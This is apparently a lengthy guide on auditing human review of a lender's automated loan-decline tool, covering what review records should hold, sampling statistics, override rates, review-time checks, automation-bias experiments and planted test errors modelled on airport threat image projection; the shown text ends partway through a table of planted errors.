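| Authority | To alter the decision | To override the algorithm | To override, and to halt the whole system | To make or change the decision |
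| Timing and workload | Before the decision applies | Suitable timing and a manageable workload | A maximum workload per shift | No mention |
| Record | How the person was involved | Documented policies and monitoring, including override rates | The grounds of every decision, and all overrides | No mention |

All four require the reviewer to have real authority, so a record that leaves out that authority is incomplete under any of them. None sets a minimum review time or rate of disagreement, and enforcement so far hasn't either. The Dutch authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over driver deactivations that involved no human intervention, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions*.

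### What the record should contain

No regulator prescribes a form for the record, so the fields below are inferred from what a company is expected to show under the four tests and the PCAOB alert. The lender's systems should fill in as many fields as possible, because a reviewer can misremember or invent what she types.

| Field | Contents | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | The documents and recommendation on her screen, in the versions of that day | System |
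| First judgement | Her provisional decision and main figure, before the tool's reasons appear | Reviewer; the system adds the time and locks the entry |
| Evidence consulted | The documents she opened and any outside checks, such as a call to an employer | System for documents, reviewer for calls |
| Reasons | The policy rule and the facts that decided the case, whether or not she agrees with the tool | Reviewer |
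| Outcome | The final decision and any change from the recommendation or from her first judgement | System, with the reviewer's explanation |
| Time | When she opened the file and decided, and when the letter went out | System |
| Authority | The largest loan she could approve alone that day, and her latest training | Staff register |

The version of each document the reviewer saw matters because a credit bureau may update its report a week after the review. An auditor who opens the new report might think the reviewer overlooked a debt that wasn't listed when she decided. The record can link to the documents instead of copying them, as long as the lender keeps the versions she saw.

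Reviewers' written reasons can also include information that the lender did not want. A reviewer might write that an applicant's income fell because of depression, although the register bans health data from the tool. For a decision about affordability, "income fell in June" is usually enough.

The first judgement is the most useful of these fields and the hardest to obtain honestly. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests in its draft that organisations sometimes have a reviewer make several decisions before the algorithm gives any input, then compare those decisions with the algorithm's output, a technique called cognitive forcing. The draft warns about anchoring, the tendency to hold on to the first piece of information one sees, even if it is only a label such as "risk".

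The lender's reviewers see only files that the tool recommends declining, so hiding the recommendation achieves nothing if they know this. Even if the lender spread 300 recommended approvals evenly through the queue, 91% of the files would still be recommended declines, and a reviewer could usually guess the recommendation.

It would do better to set aside a few sessions in which reviewers assess 300 of the quarter's declines mixed with 300 approvals, without knowing which are which. This would add the same 300 reviews, or 10%, to the total, but the first judgement in those sessions would be independent of the tool. In other reviews, the field would still record what a reviewer thought before she saw the tool's reasons, and the form should label the field that way.

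Suppose reviewers in the mixed sessions first decide to approve 30 of the 300 cases that the tool recommends declining, then change 28 of those decisions to declines after seeing the recommendation. The recommendations may reflect facts that the reviewers missed, or the reviewers may have deferred to the tool. The first explanation is more likely if the reviewers cite a specific document in their reasons for each change.

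Review time is easy to record but can be misleading. A long time may mean that the reviewer was reading the file or that she left it open while doing something else. A very short time is more informative, since nobody can read three payslips and a credit report in nine seconds.

A job title is not enough to show that a reviewer has the authority to change a decision. The Dutch draft describes a manager who sees that an automated alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but who has never been told how to change anything in the system. The lender should record the reviewer's approval limit on the day of the review, and an auditor should ask a reviewer to demonstrate an override on a test case. If the override button leads to a form that her manager must sign, she has less authority than the record indicates.

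### Two records of the same decline

On 14 August 2026 at 10:42, the loan tool recommended declining a request for €9,000 over 36 months, with a monthly payment of €290. Under the lender's credit policy, an applicant's total loan payments may not exceed 40% of average net income over the last three months. A reviewer opened the application that afternoon and confirmed the decline. The table shows two versions of the record she might have left.

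| Field | Full record | Click record |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | Application form; payslips for May, June and July; credit bureau report of 13 August | Blank |
| First judgement | Decline. Payments would take 42.3% of income. Saved at 14:12, before the tool's reasons appeared | Blank |
| Evidence consulted | Opened the form, all three payslips and the bureau report. No calls | Blank |
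| Reasons | Net income was €2,380 in May, €2,120 in June and €2,130 in July, an average of €2,210. Existing payments of €645 plus €290 make €935. The limit is €884. The tool used an income of €2,125 because it missed the handwritten May payslip. The corrected figure is still over the limit | Agree with recommendation |
| Outcome | Decline confirmed. The letter should mention that over 48 months the payment would be €228, which is within the limit | Confirmed |
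| Time | Opened 14:05, decided 14:19, letter released 14:20 | Confirmed 14:19 |
| Authority | Reviewer 4. Can approve up to €15,000 alone. Trained on 22 June 2026 | Reviewer 4 |

With the full record, an auditor can repeat the review. She averages the three payslips, adds up the payments in the bureau report and divides €935 by €2,210. If she also gets 42.3%, the reviewer applied the policy correctly. If the bureau report shows that the applicant had already repaid a loan costing €210 a month, the true figure is 32.8%. In that case, the lender turned down someone it should have accepted, and the auditor knows which debt the reviewer got wrong.

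The auditor can also use the click record to reperform the lender's decision, but not the review. The payslips are still in the loan file, so she can work out that the decline was correct. That doesn't tell her what the reviewer did, because the click would look the same after 14 minutes of reading as after none. The record does prove that reviewer 4's account confirmed the decline at 14:19. Together with the time of the letter, this could show little more than that the lender met the ICO's timing rule.

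The full record also includes an error that a count of overrides would miss, because the tool made the right recommendation using the wrong income. The same mistake could change the result in another case. If this applicant's total payments had been €860, they would have been 38.9% of her real income but 40.5% of the income the tool used, and the tool would have wrongly recommended a decline. A lender that searches its records for corrected figures can find out how often the tool misses handwritten payslips and report this to the provider.

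Even the full record does not prove that the reviewer judged independently. She knew from her queue that the tool had recommended a decline, and she may have stopped looking for reasons to approve once she had a figure above 40%. The suggestion of a longer loan makes this less likely, because someone looking only for support for a decline would not have needed to calculate it.

### Copied reasons

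One objection to requiring reasons is that a reviewer who has to give them 500 times a quarter will soon reuse the same sentence. "Income insufficient for the requested amount" fits hundreds of declines and takes a second to paste. The lender's records would then be longer without providing any more evidence of human review.

Reviewers can paste the same free-text explanation into every record, and a minimum length would only make the pasted text longer. The lender can ask for facts instead. A reviewer who must enter the average income, the payslips it came from and the total of existing payments can't reuse the last applicant's answers, because the numbers would be wrong. Software can compare her entries with the loan file and flag any mismatches. The form must not fill in the tool's figures for her, because she could then click through without checking the file.

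Careful reviewers can give identical reasons. If 400 applicants exceed the 40% limit, honest reviewers will record that reason 400 times. An auditor who searches only for repeated sentences will accuse these reviewers of copying and miss anyone who rewords the same empty remark. Checking whether the facts in each record match the applicant is more useful.

The lender should also require the same information whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees with the tool. If reviewers have to explain only their disagreements, agreeing becomes the easier choice. The Dutch draft cites research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska on an algorithm that profiled clients of Poland's public employment services. Staff rarely went against the algorithm. Their handbook stated that the system recorded any change, and one adviser recalled a trainer warning colleagues not to correct profiles, because the ministry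 would check and they would "have to explain themselves".

In the Polish office, keeping detailed review records discouraged staff from making corrections, which is the best argument against keeping such records. But the staff there feared punishment, and a company can address that fear. The draft recommends telling reviewers during training that they can reject an output without negative consequences, while still checking the quality of their work. The EDPS checklist calls for looking for root causes after a failure rather than for somebody to blame. For the lender, this could mean that a reviewer who followed the credit policy does not have to justify approving a loan that later defaults.

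Some good reasons are also hard to record on a form. In another example from the Dutch draft, an algorithm scores a job applicant's leadership qualities as nine on the basis of a cover letter. An experienced interviewer disagrees but starts to doubt her own judgement because she can't express it as neatly as a score. If only calculations counted as reasons, reviewers would be at a disadvantage whenever they disagreed with the tool. The lender should therefore accept an answer on its form such as "the July payslip looks altered and the employer has not called back", and send the case to a second reviewer.

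The draft also suggests breaking up routine with control questions and varied presentation. The lender could ask reviewers one question that changes from file to file, such as which month had the lowest income or when the oldest debt began. The answers would show that someone had looked for that fact. But the questions take time, and reviewers may learn to look up the answer and skip the rest of the file.

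Specific wording used to be fairly good evidence that a reviewer had read the file, but it no longer is. She can give the file to a chatbot and ask for a reason, and the text will probably include the right income, the right debts and a sensible remark about the handwritten payslip. The times at which she opened each document and locked her first judgement are harder to fabricate, if she cannot edit them. An auditor can also choose a few of last week's records and ask her to go through them with the files open. If she did the work, she should be able to explain why she left out a debt or accepted a blurred payslip, even if she has forgotten the applicant's name. The lender still needs planted errors to find out whether she would have noticed a mistake by the tool.

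## Samples, override rates and review times

An auditor can use a full record to repeat one review, but the lender carried out 3,000 reviews in the quarter, and an outsider is unlikely to read every record. To assess the whole quarter, an auditor has to rely on a sample of the records, the override rate and the review times in the log.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor draws 60 reviews at random and finds no failure. If a share p of all the reviews had failed, the chance of drawing 60 sound ones would be (1 − p)^60, which shrinks as p grows. The auditor looks for the value of p at which that chance is only 5%. For a sample of n records:

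(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an auditor samples 60 records and finds no failed reviews, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 4.9%, because a higher rate would produce a sample with no failures less than one time in 20. As many as 146 reviews could still have failed.

| Records tested, none failed | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failed reviews this allows among 3,000 |
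|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 339 |
| 45 | 6.4% | 193 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 146 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30 |

The formula assumes a very large number of reviews, so it slightly overstates the limits for the lender.

The limit depends on the number of records tested and hardly at all on their share of the total. The EDPS checklist recommends a defined sampling rate and gives 10% as an example. For the lender, a 10% sample would be 300 records, and the limit would be about 1%. A smaller lender with 250 declines would test 25 records at the same rate, and its limit would be about 11%.

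Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes an insurer that goes from 1,000 to 5,000 AI-assisted decisions a week while its review rate drops from 10% to 5%, which the article treats as weaker oversight. The weekly sample would still grow from 100 records to 250, so the insurer would know its failure rate more precisely. But the number of unreviewed decisions would rise from 900 to 4,750, and the sample would not protect the people affected by them.

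The limit also applies only to what the auditor counted as a failure. If a failure means "no reviewer's name on the record", 60 decisions would pass even if the reviewers had only clicked a button. A more useful definition would be "no evidence that the reviewer opened the payslips and worked out the applicant's payments". The auditor has to choose the definition before looking at the records. Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, the auditor should ordinarily count a missing record as a failure.

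### Drawing the sample

Every review in the quarter should have a chance of being selected. Suppose a manager confirmed 400 declines in one batch in the last week of September. An auditor who drew her whole sample of 60 records from July and August would see none of them. If she numbered all 3,000 reviews and had software pick 60 at random, the chance of missing the whole batch would be about one in 5,000. She should draw the sample herself after the quarter has ended, so that nobody can tidy the chosen files in advance.

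Some auditors instead pick records by hand without a deliberate pattern, which they call haphazard selection. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six large audit firms and found that five allowed it. They also cite evidence that auditors struggle to choose unbiased samples this way. For example, an auditor choosing loan files this way might skip the thickest ones, which are probably the hardest to review.

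A sample of 60 contains only about ten records from each of the six reviewers. Ten clean records are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, so the auditor cannot clear any individual reviewer. Testing 60 records for each reviewer would take 360 in total.

The sample should include approvals as well as declines, as the EDPS checklist also recommends. One reason is that when a reviewer overturns the tool's recommendation to decline, the case ends as an approval. Decline letters are a good source for finding missing reviews, but an auditor who samples only from them will never see these overrides. She needs a second sample from the log of recommendations.

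Checking some of the lender's 9,000 unreviewed approvals tests the tool, not the reviewers, but the lender has no other way to find out whether it is granting loans people can't afford. If 2% of those approvals were wrong, that would be 180 bad decisions.

### The sample sizes auditors use

Auditors choose a sample size based on the failure rate they could tolerate and how confident they want to be. In an example from the PCAOB's standard, where the tolerable rate is 5%, the results from a sample of 60 records may be acceptable with no failures and unacceptable with two or more. The standard leaves a single failure to the auditor's judgement. By the usual calculation, one failure in 60 raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 7.7%.

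GAO's financial audit manual (2026) accepts smaller samples: 45 records with no failures, 78 with one or 105 with two. These figures also assume a 5% tolerable failure rate, but at 90% confidence. GAO considers 90% sufficient because auditors also learn about the same controls from interviews, observation and other tests. The settings Christensen and colleagues collected produce samples of 22 to 59 records. The firm at the low end tolerates a 10% failure rate at 90% confidence.

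These numbers come from financial auditing, where a skipped approval often does no damage because the payment was correct anyway. Nobody has shown that a 5% tolerance is suitable for decisions about people. At that tolerance, the lender would be accepting that it may have declined 150 applicants without a proper review, although under the UK's draft guidance a person should be involved in every decision.

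A sample can't show that a reviewer made every decision to decline. Software can check part of this by comparing all 3,000 log entries with the review records and listing any without a match. The auditor can then use the sample for checks that software does badly, such as judging whether the reviewer's reasons make sense.

When a sample contains too many failures, the lender may ask for a larger one. Two of the firms surveyed would sometimes double the sample, while another usually doesn't because it expects to find more failures. GAO considers expansion generally inappropriate unless the auditor planned for it. Discarding the first sample and drawing a new one would be worse. If the true failure rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no failures 4.6% of the time, and a second attempt would raise the lender's chance of passing to 9%.

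### What an override rate can mean

Suppose again that 150 of the 3,000 recommended declines, or 5%, are wrong, but that the reviewers override only 30 of these and none of the correct ones. The override rate is then 30 out of 3,000, or 1%. The catch rate is 30 out of 150, or 20%, and the other 120 people are wrongly declined.

The same 1% fits very different situations.

| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Wrong ones caught | Override rate | Catch rate | Wrong declines sent |
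|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tool, inattentive reviewers | 150 | 30 | 30 | 1% | 20% | 120 |
| Accurate tool, careful reviewers | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1% | 100% | 0 |
| Weak tool, overrides made at random | 150 | 30 | about 2 | 1% | about 1% | about 148 |
| Bad tool, careful reviewers | 900 | 810 | 810 | 27% | 90% | 90 |

A manager who saw only the override rates might praise the reviewers in the last row and replace those in the second, who had made no mistakes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

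Clerks in the Polish job centres where staff feared having to explain their corrections overrode the profiling tool in just under 1% of cases, according to early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The tool's accuracy is unlikely to explain this low rate, because the clerks mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and the national audit office found it ineffective.

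The recorded rate may also have understated how often clerks disagreed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff sometimes worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. One of the lender's reviewers could similarly ask an applicant for a clearer payslip and rerun the application until the tool recommended approval. The log would show more than one recommendation but no override, so the lender should count repeated runs separately.

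Override rates from other fields are a poor guide because people count different things as overrides. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) cites a review of studies in which clinicians overrode about 90% of computer alerts, with results ranging from 49% to 96%. Those clinicians were dismissing pop-up warnings, not reversing decisions a system made for them.

Banking regulators have mostly treated overrides as evidence about the model. Under OCC (2011), guidance from the US regulator of national banks, a high override rate or overrides that consistently improved results were often a sign that the model needed revision. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew that guidance in April. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has no passage on overrides, excludes generative AI and sets no enforceable standards. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates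 is stricter, and under CBUAE's *Input and Output Overrides* institutions must recalibrate or replace a model whose results staff frequently and materially override.

A lender that has to prove human review has an incentive to read a high override rate as a sign of diligent reviewers instead. Both readings could be right, as in the last row of the table. To tell them apart, the lender has to know how often the tool is wrong.

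*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes this comparison for people who supervise AI in software security. In Ghanem's view, someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. The rule works well if the machine makes many errors. With an error rate of 5%, each of the lender's reviewers should see about 25 wrong recommendations in her 500 cases, and overriding none of them would be strong evidence that she wasn't reviewing. With an error rate of 0.2%, she would expect to see only one and would have a 37% chance of seeing none.

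### Blind second decisions

The lender can estimate the tool's error rate by having people decide a sample of cases again. After the quarter ends, it can hold mixed sessions like those described earlier, with 300 recommended declines and 300 recommended approvals drawn at random. This time, each file goes to a reviewer who has not handled it before and who sees neither the original decision nor the tool's recommendation. At 20 minutes a file, this takes 200 hours, or about 33 for each of the six reviewers.

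Suppose the second reviewers would approve 24 of the 300 recommended declines. Second reviewers make mistakes too, so two senior colleagues read those 24 files against the credit policy and decide that the tool was wrong in 15. The estimated error rate is 15 out of 300, or 5%, which suggests about 150 wrong recommendations in the quarter. With a sample of this size, the true rate could reasonably be from about 3% to 8%.

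The senior colleagues also read all 30 overrides and find that each was correct. The lender can then estimate the catch rate as 30 out of 150, or 20%, with a range of about 12% to 35% given the uncertainty in the error rate. Even at 35%, reviewers would have missed most of the tool's errors. The lender should also reopen any wrong declines it has found and offer those applicants a new decision.

The lender could instead have counted how many of the 15 wrong recommendations in the sample the original reviewers had caught. If they had caught three, the estimate would again be 20%, but the range would run from about 4% to 48%. Reading every override and using the sample only to estimate the errors gives a much narrower range for little extra work.

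This method works best when a written rule decides the case, such as the lender's limit on loan payments. If the decision is a matter of judgement, two careful people may disagree without either being wrong. Under the EDPS checklist, institutions document how often their operators agree with each other, which gives a baseline for judging the tool. If two reviewers working without the tool disagree on 8% of files, and a reviewer also disagrees with the tool on 8% of files, that is no evidence that the tool is worse than a person.

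Blind reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the tool. Ghanem sets out the mathematics for software testing, where the chance of missing a flaw depends on whether the same cases are hard for both the builder and the checker. Suppose the loan tool is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers miss 20% of wrong recommendations on average. About 1% of the declines, or 30, would then be wrong and go unnoticed. If the tool's errors cluster in files with blurred payslips, and reviewers miss 60% of errors in those files, the number of unnoticed errors rises to 90. A second reviewer who misreads the same payslip will agree with the tool, and the lender's estimate of its error rate will be too low. The senior colleagues should therefore read some of the cases on which everyone agreed, and call a few employers to check the income.

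### Time and workload

With the lender's 3,000 reviews spread evenly over 60 working days, each of the six reviewers handles just over eight a day. At 20 minutes a case, that takes two hours and 47 minutes a day, which leaves time for calls, breaks and difficult files.

An auditor can use the same calculation to identify a claim that cannot be true. Suppose the lender says its six reviewers now examine all 12,000 applications. Each reviewer would have about 33 a day, which would take more than 11 hours at 20 minutes each. In an eight-hour day without a break, a reviewer could spend at most 14 minutes on each file. The auditor needs only the number of cases, the staff list and the working hours, so can do this check before opening any records. An auditor could do the same calculation with the review times reported at the US insurer Cigna.

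A quarterly average can still hide days when reviewers had too little time for each case. If four reviewers confirmed 400 declines on 30 September, they averaged 100 each, which allows less than five minutes per decline in an eight-hour day. The auditor should therefore repeat the calculation for the busiest days, counting only the reviewers who were at work. She should also ask what other work they had, because under the EDPS checklist operators should do no other tasks while overseeing a system.

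Medians can be misleading in a similar way. Suppose two of the six reviewers confirm a combined 1,000 cases in under 30 seconds each, while the other four spend between 10 and 25 minutes on each case. If the longer times are evenly spread, the median for all 3,000 reviews is about 14 minutes. Ghanem suggests comparing the median review time with the time available, and this lender would pass easily even though a third of its applicants had received almost no review. Reporting the share of each reviewer's reviews that took less than a minimum time, such as two minutes, would be more informative. The lender can set that minimum by timing how long someone needs just to open and read the documents.

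Long review times also need checking. If a reviewer's log shows 40 reviews of 20 minutes each in one day, the total is more than 13 hours, so she probably had several files open at once.

### What happens when a figure becomes a target

Each of these figures becomes less reliable once reviewers or their managers are rewarded for it. If the lender required an override rate of at least 3%, its reviewers could meet the target by adding 60 random overrides to the 30 correct ones. The random overrides would catch only two or three more of the tool's errors, so the catch rate would barely rise. The other 57 or so would approve loans that the credit policy did not allow.

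The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells institutions to limit how often overrides occur. This is a sensible protection against staff who approve bad loans, but a reviewer close to her limit might confirm a decline that she knows is wrong. The lender could avoid this by treating a high override rate as a reason to investigate the tool and never as a reason to block the next override.

Speed targets also discourage overrides, which usually take longer than agreeing. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that overriding must not harm a reviewer's career where an employer measures throughput. A minimum review time doesn't solve the problem, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. If managers reward complete records, samples become less reliable because reviewers may fill in missing fields at the end of the month. The system can prevent this by locking each entry when the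 decision goes out.

Blind second decisions are harder to manipulate, but not impossible. If the lender scores reviewers on how often they agree with each other, a reviewer who is in doubt has a reason to guess what a colleague would choose. The senior colleagues who settle disagreements have even more influence on the results. If they judged the tool wrong in only six of the 300 sampled declines instead of 15, the estimated number of errors would fall from 150 to 60, and the catch rate would rise from 20% to 50% without any reviewer doing anything differently. These senior colleagues should therefore work outside the lending department, and the auditor should read the files on which they upheld the tool's decision.

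## Experiments and planted errors that test the reviewers

Blind second decisions let the lender estimate how many of the tool's errors its reviewers caught, but only after the decline letters have gone out. A more direct method is to plant errors and count the ones that people reject. Researchers do this in controlled experiments, and a company can do it by mixing planted errors into its reviewers' ordinary cases.

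### Physicians with a failing AI

In November 2026, the journal *npj Digital Medicine* published an experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the study, that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

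Every AI suggestion in the last block was wrong, so physicians could be right only by rejecting it. Their accuracy in that block is therefore also the share of AI errors they caught, which was 52% in one group and 65% in the other. Physicians who followed the AI blindly would have scored zero, so both groups were clearly doing some checking, but they still missed a third to a half of the errors. Part of the drop in accuracy may have had nothing to do with trust in the AI, because the researchers also made the audio and visual cues contradict each other in that block.

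The experiment tested a single diagnostic skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The failure was also far more abrupt than most in practice. The lender's tool is wrong in about 5% of its recommended declines, and the experiment doesn't show whether a physician would notice one wrong suggestion in 20, which could well be harder than noticing an abrupt failure. EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) warns that people become less vigilant when the system they supervise rarely fails.

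The physicians' answers about whether their AI had got worse may matter more to the lender than the accuracy figures. If most physicians didn't report the decline, the lender can't count on its reviewers to report a bad update to the loan tool, so someone has to watch the error rate across all cases.

### Hiring and lending decisions

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that is much closer to the lender's work. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They had already had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and then play a game in which each received a loan and chose how much to repay. The professionals chose from 12 pairs of these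 people. HR staff picked whom to hire, bankers picked whom to lend to, and both earned more if the person they chose did well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others saw grades from one of two AI models. The "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" one used both, favouring men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

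The professionals followed the two models equally often, and the influence was weak. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This was still enough to change who was chosen. Without AI, professionals somewhat favoured women. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women, but the bias by nationality remained.

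Like a high override rate, this frequent disagreement did not prove that the professionals were reviewing well. They rejected the fair model as readily as the discriminatory one, partly to suit their own preferences, and most would have earned more by always following either model.

The stakes were small, with bankers earning €4.40 on average, and participants had no credit policy to apply. In later interviews, some asked for better guidance on when to override an AI. The lender's 40% limit on loan payments gives its reviewers such guidance, so they may do better.

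*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, found much stronger reliance on AI. The researchers recruited 528 people in the United States online and asked them to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men based on their CVs. Four of the men, two white and two non-white, were equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, which let them set the bias exactly.

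Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. For high-status jobs, an AI that recommended only the white candidates raised the probability of a mostly white shortlist to 90%. When it recommended only the non-white candidates, the probability fell to 9%. The recommendations strongly influenced even participants who rated them as poor.

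Differences between the two experiments probably explain much of the gap. The American candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a weaker candidate, and they had little else to go on. The European applicants differed in education, income and other respects, and the professionals had stated their own preferences before they saw any recommendation.

Most of the American participants were not experienced recruiters. The researchers also discarded the 15% of rounds in which someone picked the unsuitable candidate, so the results describe people who were paying attention.

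No single shortlist in that experiment was wrong, because all four main candidates deserved an interview. The bias appeared only across many decisions. A loan reviewer who sees one application at a time can't easily see such bias either, and planted errors wouldn't reveal it. The lender could instead give different reviewers the same application under different applicant names and compare the outcomes.

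### Cases where people resisted wrong advice

Some people are much harder to mislead. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with one from the general public, and found that participants followed incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both, rejecting correct advice was significantly more common. Someone who ignored the AI entirely would never follow incorrect advice, so these low rates don't prove that participants could tell good advice from bad. The experiment also covered only wrong advice that people saw, not problems that an AI fails to flag. For the lender, such a problem would be a bad loan among its 9,000 unreviewed approvals.

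Medical trials offer better evidence that people and AI can work well together. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial from 2026 in which clinicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the trial did not establish that clinicians working with AI did better than the AI alone. That comparison matters most to a company that has to prove human review, because it shows what the person added.

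The benefit also depends on whether the AI's advice is correct. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they had been without any. Junior staff were more likely to agree with wrong output, and people deferred to the AI more when its answer was hard to check. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure made the AI's advice influence final judgements more. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, although this could lead them to ignore good advice.

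### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A popular remedy is cognitive forcing. In one version, which the Dutch draft guidance suggests, reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. Other versions make people wait, or ask them to explain why the AI might be wrong.

There are good reasons to have reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Ghanem points out that once a person has read the machine's verdict, her mistakes are no longer independent of the machine's. EDPS recommends that auditors consider whether operators should judge first, and gives the example of radiologists who do so to reduce automation bias. In *DOCUEVAL*, Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025) built this rule into software for assessing documents. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before the tool shows it beside the AI's and highlights the differences. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether this improves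 decisions, but others have tested similar techniques. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that such forcing techniques have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, at least in one-off decisions.

In the heart-sound experiment, the group of physicians who formed a view before seeing the AI's answer performed no better overall than the group that saw the answer first. In the final block, they were the group that scored 52% instead of 65%. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing techniques did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. In an older trial with medical students, cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic errors.

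With only 48 physicians divided between the groups, the 13-point gap is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but it is a better reason not to assume that the technique works. One possible explanation is that a first judgement protects only those who can solve the case unaided, which the contradictory cues in the last block made difficult. A loan reviewer with three payslips and a 40% limit can usually work out the right answer alone, so she may benefit more, though no experiment cited here has tested this.

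*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports earlier findings that people often considered the most effective forcing techniques frustrating or cumbersome. A reviewer with 500 cases a quarter could respond by entering "decline" every time before starting to read.

The lender can still record first judgements in its mixed sessions as evidence of independence, but it shouldn't claim that they make reviewers more accurate until it has tested this. It could do so by planting errors under both procedures and comparing the catch rates. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 90%, it would need about 200 planted errors under each procedure, which would take several quarters.

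### What laboratory results say about six reviewers

The lender can't work out its own catch rate from these experiments. The tasks range from heart sounds to shortlists, and the share of wrong advice was sometimes far higher than the lender's 5%. Participants usually use an unfamiliar tool for a short time, whereas the lender's reviewers have worked with theirs for months. They may have learned that it makes mistakes with handwritten payslips, or they may have stopped checking its advice.

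Participants also know they are in an experiment. Neely doubts that a credit officer approving outputs 50 times a day would do better than physicians who knew researchers were watching. His doubt is reasonable, but loan reviewers have an easier task in one respect, because they can check the tool's income figure against a document.

In the experiments, professionals in several fields followed bad advice even though they were qualified and had the authority to override it. A company therefore can't assume that its staff will catch wrong recommendations just because they have the same qualifications and authority, and an auditor can reasonably ask for a test of the lender's own reviewers. Neither a study in which physicians did badly nor one in which another organization's staff did well would show how the lender's six reviewers perform.

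### False bombs in real luggage

Airports have tested staff during ordinary work for decades. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. The screener presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, she examines the bag again without the false image, in case it also contains a real weapon. A message also appears when she misses a fictional threat (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*).

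*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these scores reflected the ability to find real weapons. The study covered about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the scores with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more projected images also did better in the covert tests, with the odds of passing rising by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in score.

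However, the scores overstated how well screeners performed. Screeners found the item in 79% of covert tests but scored higher on projected images, some of which looked artificial. In an earlier study, screeners at an international airport had judged about a third of such images unrealistic. Average scores also rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had begun to recognise the images. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%, because a test that almost everyone passes can't distinguish good screeners from average ones.

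The UK leaves less of this to individual airports. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* provides a library approved for use on screening equipment. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes how the company reviews new images for quality and consistency on behalf of the authorities. No such body approves planted errors for loan decisions, so the lender has to show its auditor that the errors it plants are realistic.

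The EDPS names threat image projection as a model for keeping people alert when they supervise automated decisions. In its checklist, the EDPS recommends regular "anomaly injections", as long as these neither impair operators' performance nor affect individuals. It also recommends that institutions measure how accurately and quickly operators respond each time.

### Planting errors at the lender

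The lender's reviewers see only recommended declines, so each planted error must be a recommendation to decline someone who meets the credit policy. The lender prepares 60 planted errors for the quarter, ten for each reviewer. It can copy the kinds of mistakes its tool has made, which it knows from past overrides and blind second decisions.

That source leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed. Omissions deserve particular attention. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and tested whether AI systems could find them. No system found seven of the errors, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting something from the paper. People may also miss omissions, since nothing on the page looks wrong.

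The planted errors should also vary, because a test with one flaw mostly measures how hard that flaw is to see. For example, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

| Planted error | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misread the income on a handwritten payslip | 15 | 14 |
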